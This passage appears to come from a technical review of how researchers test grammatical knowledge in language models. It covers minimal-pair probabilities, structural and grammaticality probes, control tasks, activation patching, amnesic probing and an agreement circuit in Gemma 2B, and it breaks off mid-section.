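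The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. People can judge an improbable sentence to be grammatical, or a common one to be ungrammatical. If a model has only a single score that falls when a sentence is either improbable or ungrammatical, it is a poor theory of what speakers know.

Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued in several papers in 2024 and 2025 that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a matched alternative differs from them. They also argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Their 2025 paper concludes that no such threshold exists. Probability often separates plausible from implausible sentences better than it separates grammatical from ungrammatical ones.

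Wang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's results depend heavily on how the sentences are paired. On subject–verb agreement, the model scored the grammatical sentence higher in 88% of pairs. When they instead compared every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, the grammatical sentence scored higher only 64% of the time. For anaphor agreement, the figure fell from 99% to 69%.

### A model of where sentences come from

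In defence of minimal pairs, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from how text comes about. A writer has a message m in mind and either puts it into words correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all m and both values of g

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and that errors produce strings close to it. Let ε be the probability of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make at that point. Suppose s is the correct wording of m and s′ contains one error. If we ignore the small chance that either string came from some other message, the formulas give

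P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) · P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) · (ε/K) · P(m)

P(s) / P(s′) ≈ K/ε

The probability of the message cancels, so the comparison depends only on the error. With an error rate of 1 in 100 and ten possible errors, the grammatical string is 1,000 times as probable as s′. But s′ is 1,000 times as probable as an unrelated grammatical sentence whose message is a million times rarer than m, even though the error lowers the probability of s′ by the same factor in both comparisons.

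Changing even one word can change a sentence's message. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People on Earth usually talk about one moon, and "The moon emerge" is most likely a mistake for "The moon emerges". When the messages are matched more closely, GPT-2 can prefer the grammatical version of even a strange sentence. In Futrell's slides, it gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰, eight times that of the same words in reverse order.

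Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with models from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. One was that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, because both depend on the same message. The correlation appeared in all the models and datasets, but was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning. This is not a demanding test, because almost any model, even one that only counted short word sequences, would give similar probabilities to two sentences that differ by one word.

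The second prediction was that differences in the models' log probabilities would correlate with differences in people's acceptability ratings. In existing studies, speakers had rated single sentences on a seven-point scale. Paired sentences that differed more in their ratings also tended to differ more in log probability. For English, this correlation was weaker when the pairs were less well matched, as the theory predicts. The Chinese data, which started from only 213 pairs, did not clearly show this.

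Finally, Hu and colleagues predicted that probability would separate unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly. They measured separation by the same kind of all-against-all comparison, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No method exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency, while the same models chose correctly in about 80% of minimal pairs. This agrees with Leivada and colleagues' findings, but Hu and colleagues can explain it without assuming that the models lack grammar.

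They also show that no threshold on raw probability can, even in principle, separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings. English has no longest sentence, and the probability of sentences eventually approaches zero as they get longer. If a model gives an ungrammatical string a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences must therefore be less probable than that string. A perfect model of English text would fail Leivada and colleagues' test for this reason alone.

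This answers the objection to minimal pairs, but not all of Katzir's argument. Hu and colleagues' formula describes the source of the text and represents messages and errors separately. Its predictions apply to any model that has learned the probabilities accurately, even if the model doesn't make that separation. To find out whether a model has a separate representation of grammaticality, researchers have to examine its hidden states. Wang and colleagues did this with a probe and found some evidence for one.

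### Does the right word make the difference?

A model might also choose the right sentence because of the wrong word. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tried to check this with four open base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Mistral 0.3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5). Two of their tasks come from BLiMP. In one, the model has to prefer "Katherine can't help herself" to "Katherine can't help himself".

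Each prompt contains both sentences. The correct prompt labels the "herself" sentence as grammatical and then the "himself" sentence as ungrammatical. The incorrect prompt swaps the sentences but leaves the labels in place. A model passes if the correct prompt has the lower perplexity. If it passes for the right reason, most of the difference in perplexity should come from the pivotal tokens, here "herself" and "himself".

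The perplexity of a single token is one over its probability. Prins and colleagues matched each token in one prompt to the same token in the other, took the absolute difference in perplexity, and computed the pivotal tokens' share of the total:

share = Σ |difference| over pivotal tokens / Σ |difference| over all tokens

This share did not correlate with accuracy across tasks. Models could do well on "herself" and "himself" even though much of the difference came from other tokens. A second measure averages the shares of the individual pivotal tokens, subtracts the median share of all tokens, and accounts for whether each change goes in the expected direction. The pivotal tokens scored at most about 50% on this measure in the BLiMP tasks. They sometimes accounted for all of the difference on DUST, a set of 2,097 pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. Prins and colleagues conclude that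 the models also rely on cues besides the expected linguistic ones.

The 50% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If two pivotal tokens together account for the whole difference, their shares add up to 100% and average 50%. Under the definition in the paper's appendix, a pair with two pivotal tokens could hardly score higher, however well the model behaved.

The first measure has no such ceiling, but the design of the prompts affects it. The second sentence in each prompt largely repeats the first, so "Katherine" is hard to predict the first time and easy the second. Swapping the sentences moves each copy of the name to the other position. If the name's probability is 1/1,000 at first mention and 1/2 when repeated, its perplexity changes by 998. If the probability of "herself" falls from 1/2 to 1/20, its perplexity changes by only 18. Some of the difference that Prins and colleagues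 attribute to other cues may therefore come from repetition, which is unrelated to gender or grammar.

Even if the whole difference fell on "herself", the model could have produced it in more than one way. It might identify "Katherine" as the subject of the clause and check its gender, or it might have learned that "herself" is common after female names. A pair like the one about Carlos and Lori can help to tell these apart, and researchers can add pairs to rule out other shortcuts, though only those they think of. But sentence pairs cannot show which hidden state contains the gender of "Katherine" or the number of "key", because a model with rotated hidden states would give every pair exactly the same probabilities as the original.

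## Probing studies: what can be read from hidden states

Researchers who want to know whether a hidden state contains the grammatical number of "key" can train a probe to read it. They run many sentences through a finished model, save the hidden states, and label each one by whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural. The simplest probe is linear, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h plus a constant:

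score = w · h + b

A positive score means singular and a negative one means plural. Training adjusts the probe's w and b until the scores fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe then correctly classifies sentences outside its training data, the hidden states encode grammatical number.

A dependency tree is harder to read from hidden states because it consists of links among all the words in a sentence, which no single label can describe.

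### From trees to distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole tree at once. Their structural probe treats a tree as a set of distances, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. For "The key to the cabinets rusts", the distances are:

| | The | key | to | the | cabinets | rusts |
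|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| key | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| to | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| cabinets | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| rusts | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Two words are linked if their distance is 1, so anyone with this table can redraw the tree, apart from the direction of the links.

The probe looks for the same distances between hidden states. Since hidden states also encode meaning and much else, it first multiplies each one by a matrix B, which can keep the syntactic part and discard the rest. For the smaller BERT, B typically turns 768 numbers into 64. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference between their vectors:

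d̂(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training chooses the B that brings these predictions closest to the true distances d(i, j) in a collection of sentences with known trees:

minimise Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |d(i, j) − d̂(i, j)|, where the outer sum runs over sentences and n is the number of words in each

The squaring matters because ordinary distances cannot reproduce most trees. In our sentence, "key" has links to "The", "cabinets" and "rusts", and any two of those are 2 apart. Two points that are each 1 away from "key" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and a third point cannot be opposite both. With squared distances, the three can lie at right angles from "key", because 1² + 1² = 2. Giving every link its own perpendicular axis reproduces any tree exactly. In his blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt reports that squared distances also worked considerably better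 in practice.

### From distances back to a tree

On a new sentence, the probe predicts a distance for every pair of words. To get a tree, researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes how Prim's algorithm does this. It starts from any word and keeps adding the shortest link between a word already in the tree and a word still outside it. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is then

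UUAS = true links recovered / all true links

Suppose the probe places the small words correctly and predicts these distances for the other three:

| Pair | True distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| key – cabinets | 1 | 1.0 |
| cabinets – rusts | 2 | 1.2 |
| key – rusts | 1 | 1.4 |

Starting from "key", the algorithm attaches "The", "cabinets", "to" and "the". It attaches "rusts" last, to "cabinets", because that is its shortest link. The probe has recovered 4 of 5 links, for a UUAS of 0.8. It missed the link between "key" and "rusts", which is the one that determines agreement. A model that used this tree to choose verb forms would write "The key to the cabinets rust".

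Three of the five links attach "The", "to" and "the" to a noun, so a probe can do well on average while often getting the verb wrong. Simply linking each word to the next would score 0.4 on this sentence. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses structural probes but also scores dependency types separately, with 42 types in its data.

Hewitt and Manning used a probe to find syntax trees in the hidden states of BERT and ELMo. According to Oliver's Notes, the probe correctly recovered 79.8% of the trees' edges (a measure called UUAS) at layer 7 of the smaller BERT and 82.5% at layer 15 of the larger one. It did not find trees in simpler vectors, including ones that ignore context. This suggests that the trees in BERT did not come from the probe alone.

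Hewitt's blog post also shows four sentences with a growing number of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The trees contained mistakes no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together. This mostly held even when he made the verb plural, so BERT was probably not just matching a singular verb with a singular noun. Four sentences are too few to measure how often this happens, and Hewitt points out that BERT had access to the verb. A model that has to choose between "rusts" and "rust" doesn't have the verb yet, so finding the link between "key" and "rusts" afterwards does not show that the model had identified the subject in time to use it.

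The probe also leaves out the direction and type of each link. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In our sentence, "rusts" has depth 0 and "key" has depth 1, so "key" depends on "rusts". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that distances alone cannot represent the presence, type and direction of links all at once, and introduces the Polar Probe. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the Polar Probe to predict labeled, directed trees. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies the 2019 method to finer contrasts, such as clauses with and without an infinitive.

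### When the probe learns the grammar itself

A probe learns from sentences that already have correct trees or labels, so a powerful enough probe may learn grammar from those examples instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve all the words of a sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy would then be weak evidence that the model had learned grammar.

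Even the difference between a probe and a parser is unclear. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a more traditional parser with the same kind of parameters. The parser scored 11.1 points higher on UUAS for English, but the probe did better on a second metric.

Hewitt and Liang's solution was to give the probe a second task that has nothing to do with grammar. In part-of-speech tagging, the real task is to assign one of 45 tags to each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. "Key" might always count as an adverb and "rusts" as a preposition. No model would have learned these tags from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

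selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For dependency links, the real task is to find the word that each word depends on. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary randomly gets one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
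|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Small neural network | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe scores a pair of words with a weighted sum of products of the numbers in their hidden states. The neural network probe was better at finding dependency links, but it was even better at learning the arbitrary rules, so its extra 3 points are not evidence that ELMo encodes more grammar. The bilinear probe also had low selectivity, which shows that a simple probe is not necessarily reliable.

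Limiting the neural network probe for parts of speech to ten internal units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's values to zero during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to contain the most grammar. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise.

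In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts got 74.48% of a control task's random tags right, which would make it unselective. But another of the paper's tests had suggested that this probe learned less by itself than the alternatives. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone. A probe can memorise a tag for "key" only if it can recognise "key" in the hidden state, so the model's representation contributes too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe.

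### Belinkov's critique

Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe score, such as 87.8, has no meaning without a comparison, because it depends on the model, the probe, and the data used to train each of them. Some studies compare it with the score from always guessing the most common label, and others with the score of a probe on an untrained model. Probes on untrained models can do surprisingly well, as Allen-Zhu and Li also found. A system built for the task and not restricted to the model's hidden states can provide an upper bound.

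Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Many prefer linear probes, but Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. If the hidden states preserve the whole sentence, they contain everything the sentence reveals about its syntax tree, but so does the plain text. For interpretability, how easily the tree can be extracted matters more than how much information is present. Voita and Titov measure this ease by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The code can be short if the model has already done most of the parsing.

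Belinkov's main objection to probes, whether simple or complex, is that their accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information they find. In one study he describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. A model can therefore encode information that is of no use for the task it was trained on.

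The evidence is mixed. Belinkov also cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract. But Tamkin and colleagues found that the features on which probes did well were often not the ones that mattered when they trained a model further on the same task.

### The results of 147 probing studies

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 studies that used probes to look for syntax in Transformers. In 85% of them, the researchers reported recovering syntactic information. The rest had mixed results or failed.

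Researchers are more likely to publish positive findings, and the review acknowledges that this may have raised the figure. About 125 of the 147 studies succeeded and 22 did not. If unsuccessful studies were only half as likely to be published as successful ones, the success rate among all studies would be about 74%. Publication bias would have to be much stronger for most studies to have failed. A larger problem is that each research team defined success for itself, and an unselective probe could have produced a successful result.

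Fifty-six studies reported where in the model probing worked best, most often in the middle layers. Other layers usually encoded syntax too, though less clearly. The studies did not agree on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin. The stronger results in the middle layers are consistent with a model gradually adding context to each word and then turning to predicting the next one.

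Probing was about equally successful for every kind of syntax, although models perform much better on agreement than on, say, argument structure. If a successful probe meant that the model could use the information well, probes should be less accurate where models perform worse. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that probing success is not a reliable measure of how well a model uses syntax. Researchers also seem to have become more cautious. After Belinkov's critique appeared in a journal in 2022, the number of probing studies on models like BERT fell from 27 that year to 11 the next.

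### Do models with more readable trees behave more grammatically?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the connection between probing and behaviour in 32 open models, from a 14-million-parameter version of ELECTRA to 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Of these, 21 predict text from left to right.

They trained three syntax probes on nearly 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. One was the structural probe. The second, the orthogonal probe, rotates the hidden states and then stretches or shrinks each axis. The third, the head-word probe, picks out the word that each word depends on, so its score also takes direction into account. For each model, they chose the layer where the probe worked best on the Treebank. They then ran the probe on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and fitted a line through the 32 models:

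BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score + error

The slope β₁ should be clearly positive if models with more readable trees are better at choosing the grammatical sentence.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least as far from zero as the observed one if there were no relationship. None of the three p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

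A good model might also have better hidden states in general, which would help with both probing and BLiMP. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on a task unrelated to syntax. It predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. Including the control probe's score in the regression reduced the structural probe's slope to 0.109, with a p-value of 0.214.

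They repeated the analysis for each category of BLiMP, which they divide into 13 categories instead of 12. For subject–verb agreement, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative (−0.108) and far from significant. Only anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", showed a significant relationship (slope 0.165, p = 0.019). The orthogonal probe gave a similar result, but the head-word probe did not.

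The anaphor result is weak evidence of syntax. A model can get many of these pairs right by matching a plural with a plural, so it would be odd for a syntax tree to matter here but not for subject–verb agreement. The control probe, which had learned nothing about syntax, also had a significant relationship with one category, irregular forms such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" (slope 0.287, p = 0.009). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the anaphor result is likely spurious.

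### The link that should matter

An average over all links could hide a relationship that depends on only one, as in our example with a UUAS of 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked only the critical link in four difficult sets of BLiMP pairs. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link connects "prints" and "aggravate". For each pair, they recorded whether the probe found this link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

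How bad this is depends on how often each outcome occurs. If the probe finds the link in a share a of the sentences, the model passes a share b of the pairs, and the two are unrelated, they will match with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Even if the probe and the model have no influence on each other, they will sometimes match by chance, because both are right or both are wrong. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, we would expect them to match 50% of the time. If both are right 90% of the time, we would expect them to match 82% of the time. A match rate of about 50% on difficult sentences is therefore roughly what we would expect by chance whenever the probe or the model is right about half the time.

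But the test has the same weakness as Hewitt's four sentences. The probe reads the link from a complete sentence that already contains "aggravate", while the model has to choose the verb before seeing it. The model might identify "prints" as the subject when it predicts the verb, but not store that link in a form the probe can read later. The low match rate is evidence against a simple connection between the recovered tree and the choice of verb, but it is weaker evidence about what the model had worked out before the verb appeared.

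Agarwal and colleagues also looked for differences within each model. If the tree helps, UUAS should be higher for the pairs that the model gets right. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets showed a significant difference in this direction in at least five of the 32 models.

### How much a null result can show

With 32 models, a correlation must be above about 0.35 to be significant at the usual threshold. The overall result for the structural probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The published slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, but also with one in which a 10-point increase in UUAS is associated with a 3-point increase on BLiMP.

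The 32 models are not fully independent, either. Four are versions of GPT-2 and four are versions of Pythia, which share much of their design. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that BLiMP scores varied too little for the head-word probe to predict them. The study included no models with more than 8 billion parameters and no tests in languages other than English.

Given these limits, we can't safely conclude that readable syntax trees and grammatical behaviour are unrelated. Still, comparing two models' UUAS would tell a developer little about which is better at English grammar. Agarwal and colleagues recommend testing behaviour instead, which challenges benchmarks such as Holmes that compare models by probing them.

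### A probe for grammaticality

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than its probabilities do. For training data, they made corrupted copies of 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and from books. A program inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five, or shuffled five neighbouring tokens. Shuffling turned "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" into "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come". Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94% of a sample of the corrupted sentences to be ungrammatical.

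The probe is linear and takes as input only the hidden state at the sentence's last token, usually a full stop. By then even a left-to-right model has processed every word. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of six base models and, for each model, kept the probe that worked best on held-out sentences of the same kind. That probe usually came from one of the middle layers.

They then tested the probe on BLiMP. Its pairs contain errors like "casseroles disgusts", which are much subtler than those in a shuffled sentence. The table gives accuracy on minimal pairs for OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

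| Category | OLMo 3: probability | OLMo 3: probe | Gemma 2: probability | Gemma 2: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 99% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| Irregular forms | 96% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 93% | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 88% | 88% | 83% | 95% |
| Ellipsis | 87% | 71% | 82% | 74% |
| Control and raising | 81% | 77% | 74% | 86% |
| Binding | 78% | 75% | 80% | 87% |
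| Filler–gap | 77% | 76% | 67% | 83% |
| Argument structure | 73% | 79% | 65% | 85% |
| Island effects | 72% | 74% | 65% | 78% |
| NPI licensing | 72% | 88% | 71% | 91% |
| Quantifiers | 64% | 70% | 62% | 84% |

For Gemma 2, the probe was more accurate than probability in ten of the twelve categories, and its overall accuracy was 88%, compared with 75% for probability. For OLMo 3, the probe's overall advantage was only about one percentage point. It was less accurate than probability in seven categories, and its gains elsewhere came mainly from negative polarity items. In all six models, probability was more accurate than the probe on anaphor agreement and ellipsis.

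The advantage was clearer when Wang and colleagues compared every grammatical sentence in BLiMP with every ungrammatical one. Probability gave the grammatical sentence the higher score 58% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The probe did so 71% to 79% of the time, and it also did better on CoLA, a collection of single sentences with acceptability labels. The probe appears to be less affected by a sentence's message, which Hu and colleagues blame for probability's poor results on unpaired sentences.

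### Is it just probability in another form?

If the probe were only reading off sentence probability, it would rank sentences in almost the same order as the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and found values from 0.09 to 0.47 across the six models and three English test sets. Adding the sentence's average log probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe.

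Using the same layer's hidden states, another probe accounted for 51% to 73% of the variation in that log probability, depending on the model and on whether the probe used every token or only the last. So the hidden states encode both likelihood and something closer to grammaticality.

The probe did substantially worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Both are grammatical, so a probe that responded only to grammaticality would be at chance. This result makes it less likely that the probe detects anything unexpected. But the probe was trained on sentences with a random word in the middle, which is more surprising than an actor winning a battle, so some of its success may come from detecting severe disruption of any sort.

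Wang and colleagues also applied the English-trained probes to six other languages, using four Llama and Gemma models. The probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general at least as well as probability did for every model and language. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.83 for Swedish and 0.65 for Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for probability, where 0.5 is chance. Probability still did better on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models.

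Probes trained on the other languages transferred less well, with scores of 0.49 to 0.60 in the smallest Llama model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned mostly from English. But they trained the English probes on corrupted text and the others on existing test sets, so the type of data used to train the probes may also have contributed.

### A few neurons, or any few

A grammaticality signal would be easier to inspect if it came from a small part of the model. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on neurons from all layers, with a penalty that forces most of the probe's weights to zero. The probe worked well on BLiMP even when limited to 0.01% of the neurons, or about ten.

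Random sets of the same number of neurons also performed above chance, though less well, especially when the sets were very small. The signal is therefore spread widely through the model, with some neurons carrying more of it than others. Finding ten useful neurons does not mean that the model computes grammaticality with those ten.

The probe also scores only the sentence as a whole. A researcher could infer from a low score for "The key to the cabinets rust" that something is probably wrong with the sentence, but not that the verb is at fault or that "key" is its subject. Reading a grammar requires those details, which the structural probe is meant to provide.

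### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

Agarwal and colleagues compared models with each other, while Wang and colleagues decoded information within one model at a time. Suppose one model has a UUAS of 0.75 and gets 82% of BLiMP right, and another has a UUAS of 0.80 and gets 80% right. UUAS would rank the second model higher even though it does worse on BLiMP, but each model could still have a direction in its hidden states that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

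The probes were also trained on different tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained their syntax probes to recover the trees of ordinary sentences, while Wang and colleagues trained their probe to tell intact sentences from corrupted ones. Recognising errors was not part of the first task, nor was identifying links between words part of the second. This could explain why UUAS was rarely higher for the pairs a model got right, even though a grammaticality probe might do well on the same sentences.

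Neither study changed anything inside a model, so neither shows whether the model uses what the probes found. The grammaticality signal at the full stop cannot have influenced the choice of "rusts", because that choice comes earlier. It might still affect what the model predicts next, since a text with one mistake is more likely to contain another. To find out what determines the verb, an experimenter would have to change the hidden states that come before it.

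## Interventions and circuits: does the model use the grammar it encodes?

An experimenter can test whether a model uses the number of "key" by changing a hidden state before the verb and checking whether the prediction changes. Activation patching, a widely used method, replaces the hidden state with one from a second sentence, so the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance how the model encodes "plural".

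### Copying a hidden state from one sentence to another

For our example, the second sentence begins "The keys to the cabinets". It has the same number of words, so every position in one opening has a counterpart in the other. The experimenter first runs the model on "The key to the cabinets" and records how strongly it favours the singular verb, as log odds:

m = log p(rusts) − log p(rust)

Next, they run the model on "The keys to the cabinets" and save its hidden states. They then run the first opening again, but replace one hidden state, at one layer and one position, with the saved one. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The effect of the patch is

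effect = m(patched run) − m(original run)

Suppose "rusts" is 8 times as probable as "rust" after "The key to the cabinets", and the reverse is true after "The keys to the cabinets". Then m is 2.08 in the first run and −2.08 in the second. If the patch reduces the odds from 8:1 to 2:1, m falls to 0.69. The effect is −1.39, a third of the −4.16 difference between the two runs.

We know the results at the bottom and top of the model in advance. At the bottom, copying the vector for "keys" over the one for "key" is the same as changing the word, so it reverses the preference completely. At the top, the model computes the verb's probabilities from the hidden state at "cabinets", so copying that state also reverses the preference, while copying the state at "key" does nothing. The information must therefore move from "key" to "cabinets" somewhere in between. Patching layer by layer shows where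 this happens, and patching the outputs of single attention heads shows which heads are involved.

Each patch needs its own run, so testing every head in GPT-3 on one pair of sentences would take 9,216 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which m changes with each number in a hidden state a:

effect ≈ ∇m · (a from the "keys" run − a from the "key" run)

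This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, but the method assumes that m changes at a steady rate between the two values. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that the method underestimated some effects in the lowest layers. They got more accurate estimates by using the gradient at ten points between the two values.

A patched run mixes hidden states from two sentences. Replacing the hidden state at "cabinets" with the one from the plural run leaves the hidden state at "key" encoding a singular noun, a combination that may never occur when the model processes ordinary text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, warns that a patch might activate dormant pathways instead of revealing the one the model normally uses. Patching can also miss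 a pathway the model does use. If two heads both bring the subject's number to "cabinets" and either one is enough, patching only one will barely change the verb.

### Erasing what a probe can find

Another method removes a property from the hidden states instead of replacing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's hidden states. They then removed the directions the probe relied on by projecting the hidden states onto the space at right angles to those directions. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what was left, until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered hidden states.

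Removing any direction could damage predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows their results for masked words.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct: original | Random directions removed | Property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 820 | 71% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 675 | 78% | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
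| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 84% | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 95 | 91% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 86% | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

The probe identified the start of a phrase about as accurately as coarse parts of speech. But erasing the information about phrase starts lowered BERT's score by only 0.6 points more than removing random directions did, compared with 21 points more for coarse parts of speech. A property can therefore be easy to decode but matter little to the output. In a version of the experiment without masking, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, although six properties are too few for a precise estimate.

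These results apply only to the last step, from the top hidden states to the predicted word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in lower layers and no longer need them at the top.

The figures for dependency labels are less informative than they look. BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so removing a nominal 820 directions erased all the information in them, and random removal did the same damage. Without masking, the procedure removed 738 directions and accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but random removal also lowered it to 12%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information matters for predicting words, but most of the damage would have occurred whichever directions they removed.

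Grammatical number involves fewer distinctions than 41 dependency labels. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) cites earlier research as showing that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to solve agreement.

### A head, a direction and a neuron

Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced agreement through Gemma 2B, a left-to-right Google model with 18 layers. Their English sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The executive that embarrassed…", and the model had to choose between verb forms like "has" and "have". Patching at the subject noun had a large effect in the lower layers. At layer 13, attention moved information about the subject's number to the last position before the verb.

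Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any head at that position. Ferrando and Costa-jussà collected its outputs for the whole dataset and found the direction along which they varied most. This one direction clearly separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural subjects.

Next in the same layer is a feed-forward network, whose neurons each respond to a direction in the hidden state. Neuron 2069 responds to the head's number signal. Its value is positive after a plural subject, which makes "are" and "were" more likely, and negative after a singular one, which makes "is", "has" and "was" more likely. A person can follow these steps from the subject to the verb.

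Head 7 spreads its attention broadly over the context, so a search for heads that attend to the subject would probably have missed it. In the middle layers, words in the relative clause receive information from the subject, and head 7 may collect the subject's number from them. A head in layer 17 attends to the subject noun and also supports the correct verb, but another head in that layer works against it. Negative values of neuron 2069 also favour a few plural verbs in other languages, such as the Italian "sembrano".

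Patching similar Spanish sentences led to the same head. To test whether its signal was the same in both languages, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction from the English sentences and added a multiple of it to the head's output in Spanish ones:

new output = old output + α · (English number direction)

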